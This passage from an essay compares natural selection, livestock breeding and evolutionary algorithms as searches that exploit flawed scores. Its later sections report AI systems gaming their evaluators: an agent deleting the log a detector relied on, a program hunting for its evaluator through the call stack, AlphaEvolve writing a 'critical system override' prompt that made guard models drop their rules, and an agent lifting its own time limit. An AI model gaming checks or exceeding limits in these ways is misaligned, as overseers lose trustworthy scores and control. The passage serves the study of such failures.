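Ronald Fisher published a much more general version of this result in 1930 and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In his wording, a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. Variance is never negative, so the theorem seems to mean that selection cannot lower average fitness. Fisher compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics.

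Yet average fitness can fall even when selection is the only thing changing the population. Trees provide a standard example. A bush that evolves a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, but it has to spend energy on the trunk that could have gone into fruit. Suppose that each plant has one neighbour, chosen at random, and that plants leave these numbers of offspring:

| | Next to a bush | Next to a tree |
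|---|---|---|
| Bush | 5 | 1 |
| Tree | 6 | 2 |

Whatever its neighbour is, a plant leaves one more offspring as a tree than as a bush. When half the population are trees, a tree leaves four offspring on average and a bush leaves three, as in the Price calculation, so trees rise to 57 per cent. The extra trees cast more shade, so a tree now leaves only 3.71 offspring on average and a bush 2.71, and average fitness drops from 3.5 to 3.29. It keeps dropping until every plant is a tree and leaves two offspring, although every plant left five when they were all bushes. A lone bush in this forest would leave only one, so selection would not bring bushes back.

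Fisher constructed such a case himself in 1941. In 1972, Price worked out that Fisher had probably meant his theorem to cover only part of the change in average fitness. In the forest, that part is the rise of 0.07 that the growing share of trees would have caused if trees and bushes had kept their old fitness. The extra shade lowered average fitness by 0.29, for a total fall of 0.21.

In sexual populations, Fisher held fixed the average effect of each allele. This is roughly how much fitness would change if a randomly chosen individual had one more copy of the allele. Biologists find it by fitting a straight line to the fitness of the genotypes. The variance in the theorem is the additive genetic variance, which is the part of the variance in fitness that these average effects account for.

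Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, thinks that Fisher picked out the right part. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2018), he argues that selection acts at a particular moment and has no foresight, so we should not credit it with later changes in fitness. He also considers a population with no fitness differences, where selection can have no effect. Fisher's part is then always zero, as it should be, but other parts may not be. For example, if plants fertilize themselves, the share of plants with two different alleles halves each year, and this alone can change the average of a trait such as height.

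The philosopher Jonathan Birch disagrees in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. Selection changes how common each allele is, which often changes the alleles' average effects, so a measure of what selection does should include those changes. In the forest, selection made trees more common and so caused the shade. Other writers defend Fisher by saying that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, where a gene's environment includes the other genes around it. Birch replies that this defense doesn't help when selection cannot act without changing that environment.

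Grafen gives a good reason for isolating Fisher's part, and it doesn't depend on the total rising. But Birch is right that we can't conclude from a theorem about the 0.07 whether the forest will end up with more or fewer offspring per plant.

The trees spread by leaving more offspring than the bushes did, so they did not cheat. The result would defeat the purpose of a forester who wanted as many seedlings as possible, but selection between neighbouring plants never depended on that purpose.

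### Whether organisms maximize fitness

Even when average fitness falls, each organism may be doing as well as it can. In the forest of trees, no plant could leave more offspring by being a bush. Biologists who study animal behaviour often rely on this idea. They treat an animal as if it were an agent choosing whatever would maximize its fitness, without supposing that it actually thinks this way. Birch quotes a textbook in which Davies, Krebs and West write that individuals "should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness".

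Grafen has tried to give this way of speaking a mathematical foundation, in a project called Formal Darwinism. He starts with a set of possible phenotypes and a quantity for the organism to maximize, and uses the Price equation to connect them with changes in gene frequencies. If every individual has the best phenotype in the set, there are no fitness differences for selection to act on, and no other phenotype in the set would spread if it appeared. If all fall equally short of the best, there are still no differences, but a better phenotype would spread. If individuals differ, each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with the quantity. If there are no differences and no better phenotype is available, everyone must have the best one. Grafen later extended the results to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximize.

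Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they show that evolution stops where organisms maximize fitness. One of his counterexamples is sickle-cell anaemia. A single copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against malaria, while two copies cause a severe disease. Suppose that fitness is 0.9 for people with no copies, 1 for people with one copy, and 0.2 for people with two. With random mating, the allele settles at about 11 per cent of all copies of the gene. Evolution then stops, even though only about 20 per cent of people have the fittest genotype, which is a single copy of the allele.

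Conversely, suppose everyone in a population has one copy of each of two alleles, and therefore the best possible phenotype. Grafen's conditions hold, because there are no fitness differences and nothing better is available. But if these people mate at random, a quarter of their children will have two copies of one allele and a quarter two copies of the other, so half of the next generation will be worse off.

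The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares a population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before it reaches its final one. A mutation might one day protect people from malaria without causing anaemia, and the population would then leave the sickle-cell stop. But this requires the right mutations and an environment that stays the same for long enough, and Grafen's proofs assume no mutations. Birch concludes that biologists should look for the conditions under which selection maximizes fitness, then show that a particular trait evolved under them. Smith and colleagues also decline to claim that selection maximizes fitness under any definition of fitness.

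The evidence favours this more cautious position. The position also removes a reason to suspect exploitation wherever organisms fall short of the best design. Sickle-cell anaemia, for example, results from the way alleles are inherited, rather than from a variant exploiting a flaw in the criterion. Each child receives one allele from each parent, and two parents who are protected from malaria can both pass on the sickle-cell allele.

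### Whether selection is for traits or for fitness

Kaj Sotala, who has written on AI and on human motivation, doubts that evolution selects for fitness. He thinks that selection favours particular traits, that the favoured traits change with the environment, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them.

Sotala imagines breeding peppered moths for a pale colour. At the start, 60 per cent of the copies of a colour gene are pale alleles. He lets all the palest moths breed but only some of the others, and in the next generation the pale allele makes up 67.5 per cent. He can then calculate that each pale allele left 45 copies on average and each dark one 32.5. But he finds it odd to call this breeding for fitness, because he was breeding for paleness, and whatever colour he had chosen would have turned out to have the highest fitness. The equations are the same when birds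 do the selecting instead of a breeder.

In nature, the favoured traits can reverse. Some bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote, and they spread by killing bacteria that lack the antidote. Once all the survivors have it, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. With the toxin gone, the antidote is a waste too, and bacteria that make neither take over until the toxin becomes useful again. Sotala sees no single thing that selection was optimizing for throughout this cycle.

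He has some support among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Matthen and Ariew, who regard the fitness that biologists use for prediction as "a measure of evolutionary change not a cause". On this view, when birds in a wood eat moths, fitness is our summary of the results.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, replied to Sotala that the favoured traits are not random. In nature, the surroundings determine whether being pale or dark helps moths survive and reproduce, and moths of the helpful colour become more common. A breeder instead chooses a colour first and then breeds moths that have it. Gao compared evolution to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Early in training, a tactic might earn rewards because it beats weak opponents, and later it might stop earning them because the opponents have learned a defence, but the program is rewarded for winning throughout.

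Sotala answered that AlphaGo's training always pushes it towards winning positions, whereas selection on the bacteria first favours a toxin and then works against it. He thought this was more like rewarding a program for winning and then, once it won regularly, rewarding it for losing. But the reversal is in which tactic works for the bacteria. A good Go player may attack in one position and retreat in the next while still playing to win. Similarly, bacteria with the toxin and bacteria without it both spread by leaving more descendants than their competitors.

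Sober's toy helps to decide between the two descriptions, because it would have let a small red ball through as easily as a small green one. Suppose that a pale, foul-tasting moth had appeared in a sooty wood, and that the birds had learned to avoid its kind. It would have spread just as the dark moths did. If darkness had been the criterion, this moth would have got round it. But the only way to pass is to have more surviving offspring, and the moth would have done that. The abstract criterion therefore stays the same when the favoured trait changes, and it covers traits that nobody had thought of.

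Sotala is right that the abstract criterion predicts very little by itself. To know which moths will spread, we have to know about the birds that eat them and the bark they rest on. He is also right that a population faces only particular conditions, which is a reason to doubt that selection would give animals a general desire for fitness. He then argues that people still want most of what selection favoured in their ancestors. But that claim is about the products of selection, and it could be true whether we call the criterion fitness or a long series of traits.

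### Traits and molecules

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an essay by peralice, argues that selection operates on Mendelian genes rather than molecular ones. A Mendelian gene is a unit of heredity, named after Gregor Mendel, who worked out rules of inheritance long before anyone knew what DNA was. A molecular gene is a DNA sequence that a cell transcribes to make a functional product. According to the essay, selection depends on the spread of a heritable trait, whatever material encodes it. People sometimes describe evolution's criterion as the number of copies of a molecule, because genes consist of DNA, and the essay argues that this confuses the two meanings of "gene".

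The essay's evidence is that organisms generally make only as many copies of their DNA as they need, and human red blood cells even get rid of the nucleus, where the DNA is. DNA accounts for a very small part of the energy many animals use to stay alive, so they could copy their genome a few extra times in every cell with almost no extra energy. If selection favoured whatever made the most DNA, we should expect to find these extra copies everywhere.

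A count of DNA molecules would be easy to exploit. An animal could raise its count enormously by filling its body with spare DNA, without leaving any more young. If selection's criterion were the number of molecules, evolution should have produced many such animals. The lack of them is good evidence that selection does not depend on the number of molecules, which is a stand-in some people use when they talk about evolution.

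"Heritable traits" is more accurate but still slightly imprecise. A change in DNA that has no effect on the organism can become common because it lies next to a useful gene, much as green balls reach the bottom of Sober's toy because they are small. The essay also allows for exceptions such as transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome. These can spread without giving the organism any useful trait, but only when the extra copies get into eggs or sperm. The relevant measure is how many descendants inherit a variant, and that number doesn't increase when a laboratory makes billions of copies of a piece of someone's DNA.

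## Breeding and laboratory selection for a chosen trait

Unlike nature, breeders select by a score they choose in advance, much as engineers choose a loss before training an AI model. Selective breeding is the kind of biological selection most like AI training, and farms and laboratories have kept records of it for decades.

### The breeder's equation

Suppose a farmer weighs a herd of pigs and breeds only from the heaviest. The selection differential, S, is the average weight of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole herd. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in weight that comes from additive genetic differences, the kind that parents reliably pass on. The breeder's equation predicts the response, R, which is the change in average weight from one generation to the next:

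R = h² × S

If the herd averages 100 kg, the parents average 110 kg and heritability is 0.4, the offspring should average 104 kg. The parents' other 6 kg came from things they can't pass on, such as a good pen or a full stomach on weighing day. The top scorers are overrated, as the optimizer's curse predicts, but this kind of luck only slows the farmer's progress and doesn't build up over generations, whereas a heritable trait that inflates the score does.

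Selection on one trait also shifts other traits that depend on the same genes, which breeders call a correlated response. If we measure each trait in units of its own genetic standard deviation, the expected change in the second trait is the change in the first multiplied by the genetic correlation between them. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites an estimate of −0.18 for the correlation between protein yield and daughter pregnancy rate in US dairy cows. (The pregnancy rate is the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period.) Breeders who raise protein yield by one genetic standard deviation should expect the pregnancy rate to fall by 0.18 genetic standard deviations.

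### A score that measures two things

Now suppose that the farmer wants lean meat, but the scale weighs fat too. A pig's weight is then

weight = meat + fat + chance

where "meat" and "fat" stand for what the pig can pass on, and "chance" for everything it can't. Let V_M and V_F be the genetic variances of meat and fat, and V_P the variance of weight. If the three parts vary independently,

response in meat = S × V_M / V_P

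response in fat = S × V_F / V_P

The total response divides between meat and fat in proportion to their genetic variances. If these are 30 kg² for meat and 10 kg² for fat, and the phenotypic variance in weight is 100 kg², heritability is 0.4 as before, and the herd's 4 kg gain consists of 3 kg of meat and 1 kg of fat.

A stricter farmer, whose chosen parents average 120 kg, would gain 6 kg of meat and 2 kg of fat. So a flaw in the score doesn't by itself make selection self-defeating, however hard the farmer selects. But if selection uses up the genetic variation in meat first, all later gains will be fat.

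If the genes that add fat also reduce meat, the covariance between the two, C, is negative. The response in meat becomes S × (V_M + C) / V_P, and the response in fat becomes S × (V_F + C) / V_P. Suppose V_M is 10, V_F is 30, C is −15 and V_P is still 100. With the original parents, the herd gains 1.5 kg of fat and loses 0.5 kg of meat. The farmer sees average weight rise by 1 kg and may think the programme is working.

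This happens only if the covariance outweighs the variance of the wanted trait, which requires that the unwanted part vary more than the wanted part and that the two be strongly negatively correlated.

### Muir's hens

Egg producers usually keep several hens in a cage, where the hens may peck one another to death. Nobody can tell which hen in a shared cage laid an egg, so breeders who wanted individual records moved candidate hens into single cages and counted their eggs there. William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, suspected that this was the wrong test for birds whose descendants would live together.

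In 1982 Muir started a line of White Leghorns in which he kept or rejected all the hens in a cage as a group. The hens in each cage had the same father. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reported that annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of that increase came from survival, since the average hen lived 348 days of the year instead of 169, but the hens also laid more often.

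The unselected control hens in this experiment lived alone, so the figures don't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages over the same years. That gap matters because deaths from pecking depend heavily on conditions. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) describes another programme in which hens bred for survival outlived their controls by 13 and 19 days in two generations, but died 12 days sooner than the controls in another.

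*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later comparison of three lines of hens: the group-selected line, an unselected line from the same commercial stock, and a new sample of that stock, taken after the company had bred it for another 20 years using records from single cages. Alone in a cage, the newer commercial hens laid the most eggs and the unselected hens the fewest. In cages of twelve, the group-selected hens laid the most. By 58 weeks of age, 89 per cent of the newer commercial hens in those cages had died, against 54 per cent of the unselected hens and 20 per cent of the group-selected ones. The researchers left the hens' beaks untrimmed and the lights on full. Farmers at the time trimmed beaks and dimmed the lights to prevent such deaths, so the commercial line would have done much better on a farm.

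None of the published experiments had a line bred from the most productive hen in each cage. The commercial hens lived alone while the company counted their eggs, so they couldn't raise their counts by pecking other hens. People often tell this story differently. For example, the introduction to an interview with Muir in ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016) describes an experiment that bred from the most productive hen in each cage of nine, and so from the biggest bully.

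Their aggression is therefore better explained as a correlated response. The company's score left out how a hen treated her neighbours, and 20 years of selection made that treatment worse. This is exploitation by the search, because the company selected hens on a score that omitted part of what egg producers needed. It is not evidence about whether a hen cared how many eggs she laid or how many the company recorded.

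### Animals that gain at a neighbour's expense

The bullying in the popular story can still happen when breeders score individuals that live in groups. Suppose a gene makes a hen lay two more eggs but makes each of her eight cage-mates lay one fewer. She scores higher than her cage-mates, although the cage as a whole produces six fewer eggs. Once every hen has the gene, each gains two eggs and loses eight, so they all lay six fewer than before, like the trees that shaded one another until they all had fewer offspring.

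Ellen and colleagues put this into a formula. A hen's genes have a direct effect on her own record, A_D, and a social effect on the record of each cage-mate, A_S. In a group of n hens, her total breeding value is

A_D + (n − 1) × A_S

A breeder who selects the best individuals from groups of n unrelated hens makes progress only if Var(A_D) + (n − 1)Cov(A_D, A_S) is positive, where A_D is a hen's heritable effect on her own trait and A_S is her heritable effect on the trait of each groupmate. This is the same problem as with meat and fat, except that the harm is to other animals and increases with group size.

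The sum is negative in some populations but not in others. Ellen and colleagues used published genetic estimates to predict how one generation of selection would change survival in laying hens if the parents scored one standard deviation above average. In crossbred hens, selecting individuals from unrelated groups would shorten survival by 8.1 days, while selecting whole cages of full sisters would lengthen it by 24.1 days. In purebred hens, where the estimates showed no clear conflict between the two effects, even individual selection would lengthen survival by 9.7 days.

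Muir tested the idea on Japanese quail. He fed them once a day and limited their access to the feeder, as *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes. In one line he selected birds only for the direct effects of their genes on their own weight. After 23 rounds of selection the birds were no heavier, and more of them were dying. A second line, selected for social effects as well, gained weight.

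In a later experiment, Muir and his team used the same selection method on two lines of quail and varied only whether the birds lived with relatives or in random groups. The line housed with relatives gained 1.30 grams per round of selection, while the other gained 0.13 grams, which was indistinguishable from zero. Relatives share many genes, so a bird that carries a gene for bullying is likely to have cage-mates that bully it too, and its own weight then reflects some of the harm the gene causes.

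Earlier experiments on flour beetles gave similar results. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade tried to breed beetles for larger populations. Ellen and colleagues report that selecting individuals made the next generation's populations smaller, while selecting whole groups let him raise or lower population size. Muir told ProSocial World that, as a student, he had also selected groups of these beetles for survival on very little food. He said the resulting beetles grew fast, pupated first and ate the slower pupae, so they survived by finding another source of food.

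The quail and beetles are clearer cases of exploitation by the search than the commercial hens, because harming others could itself raise the score. If we treat the cage as the whole, they are also cases of exploitation by a part, like the relay runner who hands over the baton early. But a quail that pushes others off the feeder may want only food, so we have no evidence here of exploitation by the product.

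### Milk and fertility

Between 1964 and 2004, annual milk yield per US Holstein cow rose 79 per cent, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, and the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Starting in 1964, the University of Minnesota kept an unselected line of Holsteins under the same management as a line selected for milk. According to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, yield and fertility both stayed level in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trends. This is strong evidence that selection, rather than changes in feed or farm routines, caused much of the decline in fertility.

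*Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* describes how breeders had selected almost entirely for milk because they expected better management to make up for any loss of fertility, but management did not make up for it. The mistake probably lasted longer because fertility has low heritability. Only about 4 per cent of the variation in daughter pregnancy rate is additive genetic variation, so a drop of 0.18 genetic standard deviations is less than 0.04 of the total standard deviation, which is too small for a farmer to notice by comparing one cow with the next.

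The Holsteins' high yields were real, so this is a milder kind of exploitation than a runner's false time. Breeders wanted profitable cows and used milk yield as a proxy for profit. Selection kept raising yields while another part of the breeders' goal got worse, which is roughly what Rohin Shah's position predicts. Nothing suggests that the cows were trying to raise their recorded yields.

Other livestock have had similar problems. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, conclude that breeding goals centred on growth led to the neglect of fertility, welfare and health. In turkeys, *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* links rapid weight gain to weaker bones and tendons, which must then support a heavier bird.

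### Enzymes and other molecules

Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the directed evolution of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. In this method, a researcher makes random changes to the gene for an enzyme, puts the altered genes into microbes, tests the enzymes that the microbes make, and starts the next round from the best. In her Nobel lecture, Arnold (2018) says that fitness in this search "is performance and is defined by the artificial selection I impose".

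Arnold's "first law of directed evolution" is that you get what you screen for. She illustrated it on Science Friday with a request for a laundry enzyme that would work at all temperatures. She had no way to test whether an enzyme removed stains, so she offered to breed one for temperature but bet that it would "forget how to take stains off of clothes". Most random changes to a protein have no effect or do damage, and a screen that doesn't test for stain removal won't weed out the changes that ruin it.

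Phage display, another laboratory method, has produced actual cases of what she predicted. Researchers fix a target protein to a plastic dish and pour on a huge collection of viruses, each with a different short protein fragment on its surface. They wash the dish, grow more of the viruses that remain, and repeat. They want fragments that bind to the target, but some of the surviving viruses bind to the plastic instead.

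This is exploitation by the search, and it involved no aim, because a protein fragment can't intend to stay on a dish.

### Why breeding still mostly works

Despite all this, dairy breeding did increase milk yields, and Muir did breed peaceful hens. One reason is that breeders choose among animals much like the ones they already have. Each generation moves the average only a little, and no pig's measured weight is a hundred times its true weight. A laboratory that pours billions of viruses over a dish gives unusual solutions many more chances to appear.

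Small steps also give breeders time to notice a problem, but only if the problem is visible. Hen deaths are easy to notice, but the time Holsteins needed to conceive rose by only 30 days over about 40 years. That is less than a day per year, and breeders needed good records to distinguish it from ordinary variation.

Once breeders notice, they can change the score. Net Merit, the index that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses to rank dairy animals by expected profit, gained a measure of cow fertility in August 2003. VanRaden and Seykora (2003), in *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit*, gave it 7 per cent of the total emphasis. The correction was small, since the new formula had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one for recently tested bulls. Milk and fertility never conflicted completely, so breeders could look for bulls that were good for both. According to *New composite traits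 for joint improvement of milk and fertility trait*, most countries now include fertility in their indices, which has slowed the decline in fertility. The version of Net Merit that USDA (2026) documents also covers health, calving, feed and the survival of young cows.

These repairs work partly because the animals don't look for ways around them. When the formula changed in 2003, a flaw in the new version could do harm only if some cows already had genes that benefited from it, or acquired them by chance.

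A corrected score can still be wrong for a new purpose. Muir told ProSocial World that Newsham Hybrids, a pig-breeding company, had used group selection with great success until it was sold. The new owners got rid of the peaceful lines because those pigs lost fights when farmers mixed them with pigs from other lines. Selecting on the scores had favored pigs that got along with others of their own line, but the new owners wanted pigs that could stand up to unfamiliar ones.

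## Computer evolution that exploits its fitness function

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that breeds designs much as a farmer breeds pigs. Engineers use it to find shapes, circuits or programs that they can't easily design by hand. Each design is scored by code instead of a scale, and the code does exactly what its author wrote, including any mistakes. A computer can also test far more variants than a farm can raise.

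### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Suppose a programmer wants a simulated creature that walks. Its genome is a list of numbers that set the sizes of its body parts and the movements of its joints. A typical algorithm runs like this:

1. Create a population of, say, 200 creatures with random genomes.
2. Run each creature in a physics simulator and give it a score, such as its average speed.
3. Keep the 40 creatures with the highest scores and delete the rest.
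4. Copy the survivors' genomes until there are 200 again, changing a few numbers at random in each copy.
5. Go back to step 2.

Programmers call the scoring code a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares it to a horse breeder who mates the fastest horses. The name is slightly misleading, because a creature with a high score is fit in the biologist's sense, since it leaves more copies of its genome, but may still fail to do what the programmer wanted.

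### Falling bodies and faulty simulators

Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of such failures. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or a snake-like crawl. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault, which carried them further.

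Selection might favour tall bodies that fall over because a taller body moves further when it falls. When a rigid pole topples around its foot, its middle moves sideways by half the pole's height. Over a ten-second test, a 2-metre pole therefore averages 0.1 metres per second, and a 20-metre pole averages 1 metre per second. Every small increase in height raises the score, so selection can favour taller bodies from the first generation, whereas a leg may gain nothing until several of its parts work together.

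Sims repaired the test by giving each creature time to fall before the measurement began. Peter Krcah was less successful when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times better than before, but when Krcah watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole that kicked off, toppled head first and swung its foot into the air.

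Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. Sims's simulator calculated motion in short steps, using an approximation that became inaccurate when parts moved fast. Some swimmers twitched small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Sims corrected the physics, and later creatures evolved realistic ways to swim.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop a plane when its hook catches a cable on an aircraft carrier. A good program had to keep the forces on the plane and pilot low. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the force exceeded the largest number the computer could store, and the stored value rolled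 over to zero.

This is the kind of rare but enormous error that Alex Turner's argument depends on, and Feldt's algorithm found it without studying the grader.

### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution, scoring each altered program by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

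In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though manual inspection showed that they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and without them the test gave full marks to every program. The deletion gave that program no advantage over the others, but selection could no longer favor good programs over bad ones. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg's users eventually got working repairs by rewriting the scores or forbidding certain actions.

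One case in the collection involves programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. They have no fitness function, since the programs that copy themselves fastest become more common. Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from getting faster so that he could study something else. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

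Ofria had always used the same inputs in the test environment. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and copied quickly outside it. He made the test inputs match the normal ones, but the programs then evolved to randomly skip the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

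Before Ofria added his test, these programs, like wild moths, had no score to exploit. His test introduced a measured copying rate that could differ from the real one, and selection soon favoured programs whose two rates differed.

### Language models as a source of variation

In the newer systems, such as FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the variants. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how AlphaEvolve gives some of the better-scoring programs to a language model, which writes altered versions. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program, and the best ones become the next parents. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) illustrates this with a program that proposes centres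 for a set of circles. The evaluator calculates the largest radius the circles can have, and AlphaEvolve keeps rewriting the program to increase it.

Terence Tao, who worked on the project with Georgiev, writes in *math discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their evaluators. In one problem, they wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally distant from four others. Their evaluator treated two distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny amount. AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place, so the evaluator counted the distances as equal. To prevent such exploits, Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the range in which each true value must lie.

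The AI CUDA Engineer, a system from the company Sakana AI, evolved kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. A kernel was supposed to give the right answer as fast as possible. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Sakana used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to propose kernels, and announced that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Outside analysts could not reproduce the speeds. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes Sakana's later admission that the system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

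*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a trick of this sort, in which the kernel does nothing and the evaluator reads its "output" from memory that still holds an earlier result. Overwriting that memory before each test would expose such a kernel. The lab has since made its tests more robust and published guidance on checking whether a claimed speed is plausible.

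The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) evolves coding agents, which are language models that can edit and run software. Each agent rewrites its own code to produce the next one. In one experiment, the researchers tried to evolve agents that would stop hallucinating that they had used tools they had never run. The detector for these false claims relied on a log of the agent's activity. One agent removed the logging and got a high score because the detector had nothing left to find. Agents cheated like this more often when the researchers did not hide the checking functions from them.

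*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a later case, in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs to schedule work in a data-centre network. Legitimate programs scored up to about 0.01. One program with an inflated score examined the call stack, the computer's list of functions in progress, to find the evaluator that was running it. It then tried to use the evaluator to score many possible answers and return the best. The researchers noticed this by reading the code and discarded every program that scored above 0.015. This filter is crude because it would also discard a real breakthrough and miss exploits that scored below the cutoff.

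### Selection and understanding

Sims's creatures could not have known what he was measuring. A tall body falls because of its shape, whether or not anyone scores it. Blind variation and selection are therefore enough to exploit a flawed score, as Rohin Shah's position predicts. Feldt's brakes and the program that deleted the answer files are further examples.

Ofria's programs look more like schemers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, refers to the programs' "understanding of the test". But a rule that stops copying when the program receives certain numbers would produce the same behaviour, and selection would favour that rule whether or not anything in the program represented a test.

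A language model, by contrast, can read the evaluator's code or guess how it was written. The scheduling program looked for functions with names like "sim", "eval" and "runner". Random changes to code would almost never produce those names, and only a writer that expected an evaluator to be nearby would have reason to look for them.

The best evidence of understanding comes from a logic puzzle that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve. Three guards stand before three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked two yes-or-no questions in English and then opened a door. Its score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. The researchers had cheap language models play the guards.

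Within minutes AlphaEvolve found questions that would guarantee $110 if the guards followed the rules. Yet the program averaged only $83, because the cheap models got confused by questions about what they would say if asked something else. AlphaEvolve identified this problem in its written reasoning and began to reword the questions. One clearer version earned $93 and another $94. Eventually it produced a message that earned the full $110. The message began "Attention: A critical system override is now in effect" and told the guard to forget its rules and speak only the truth.

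The first rewordings were genuine attempts to clarify a question, but the last one defeated the puzzle. All of them came from the same correct diagnosis that the guards were the weak point. Selection still mattered because it showed which wordings worked, but the language model was no longer trying changes blindly.

It is harder to infer understanding from a finished exploit alone. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier. Such an exploit need not show cunning, since GenProg had done something similar by deleting files, with no language model involved. FunSearch used small models and millions of samples, so it may have found the trick by trying many things. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs only thousands of samples, so its results depend less on chance.

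AlphaEvolve's language model resembles the runner in the athletics club who checks the stopwatch, because it is given earlier programs and the task of writing ones that score better. The programs it writes need not aim at anything. So when the search exploits its fitness function, a model that aims at the score may be involved, even though the search selects programs and not the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine combines the two roles, because the agent that the search keeps also writes the next version.

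These systems closely resemble the actor-grader arrangement that Turner advised against, and the guard puzzle fits his prediction that a capable actor will look for ways to fool its grader. The puzzle is weaker evidence about whether training gives models such an aim, since AlphaEvolve's users ask it for high scores.

A language model can also get around a restriction without any selection between variants. The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research, once ran into a two-hour limit on its experiments. It edited the code to allow four hours instead of making the code faster.

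### Repairing the evaluator

Mathematicians can often make an evaluator much harder to exploit, because they can state exactly what they want. Georgiev and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to look for the largest sofa that can be moved around a right-angled corner in a corridor. An evaluator that checked the sofa's position only at certain moments might miss it passing through a wall in between. Theirs counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02 per cent of the best possible area.

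The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved on the best known result in 23 of them, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). A search that readily exploits bad evaluators can therefore do valuable work with good ones. This doesn't refute Turner's claim about graders, which concerned plans whose value people can't define so precisely.

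Even a precise score may cover too few cases. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a method of tiling square grids of any size, but tested its results only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 16 or 25. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those grids, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

A sound fitness formula also fails if the evolving program can interfere with the code that applies it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), an AlphaEvolve user describes a program that created a new type of list and redefined its "length". AlphaEvolve now has a second language model that criticizes an evaluator before the search starts, using a catalogue of known tricks. This model catches many common weaknesses, but new exploits still appear during the search.

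One defence is to check the result separately after the search. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to lower a bound on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. The researchers then rounded the solution to exact fractions and recalculated the bound without the rounding errors that a search might exploit.

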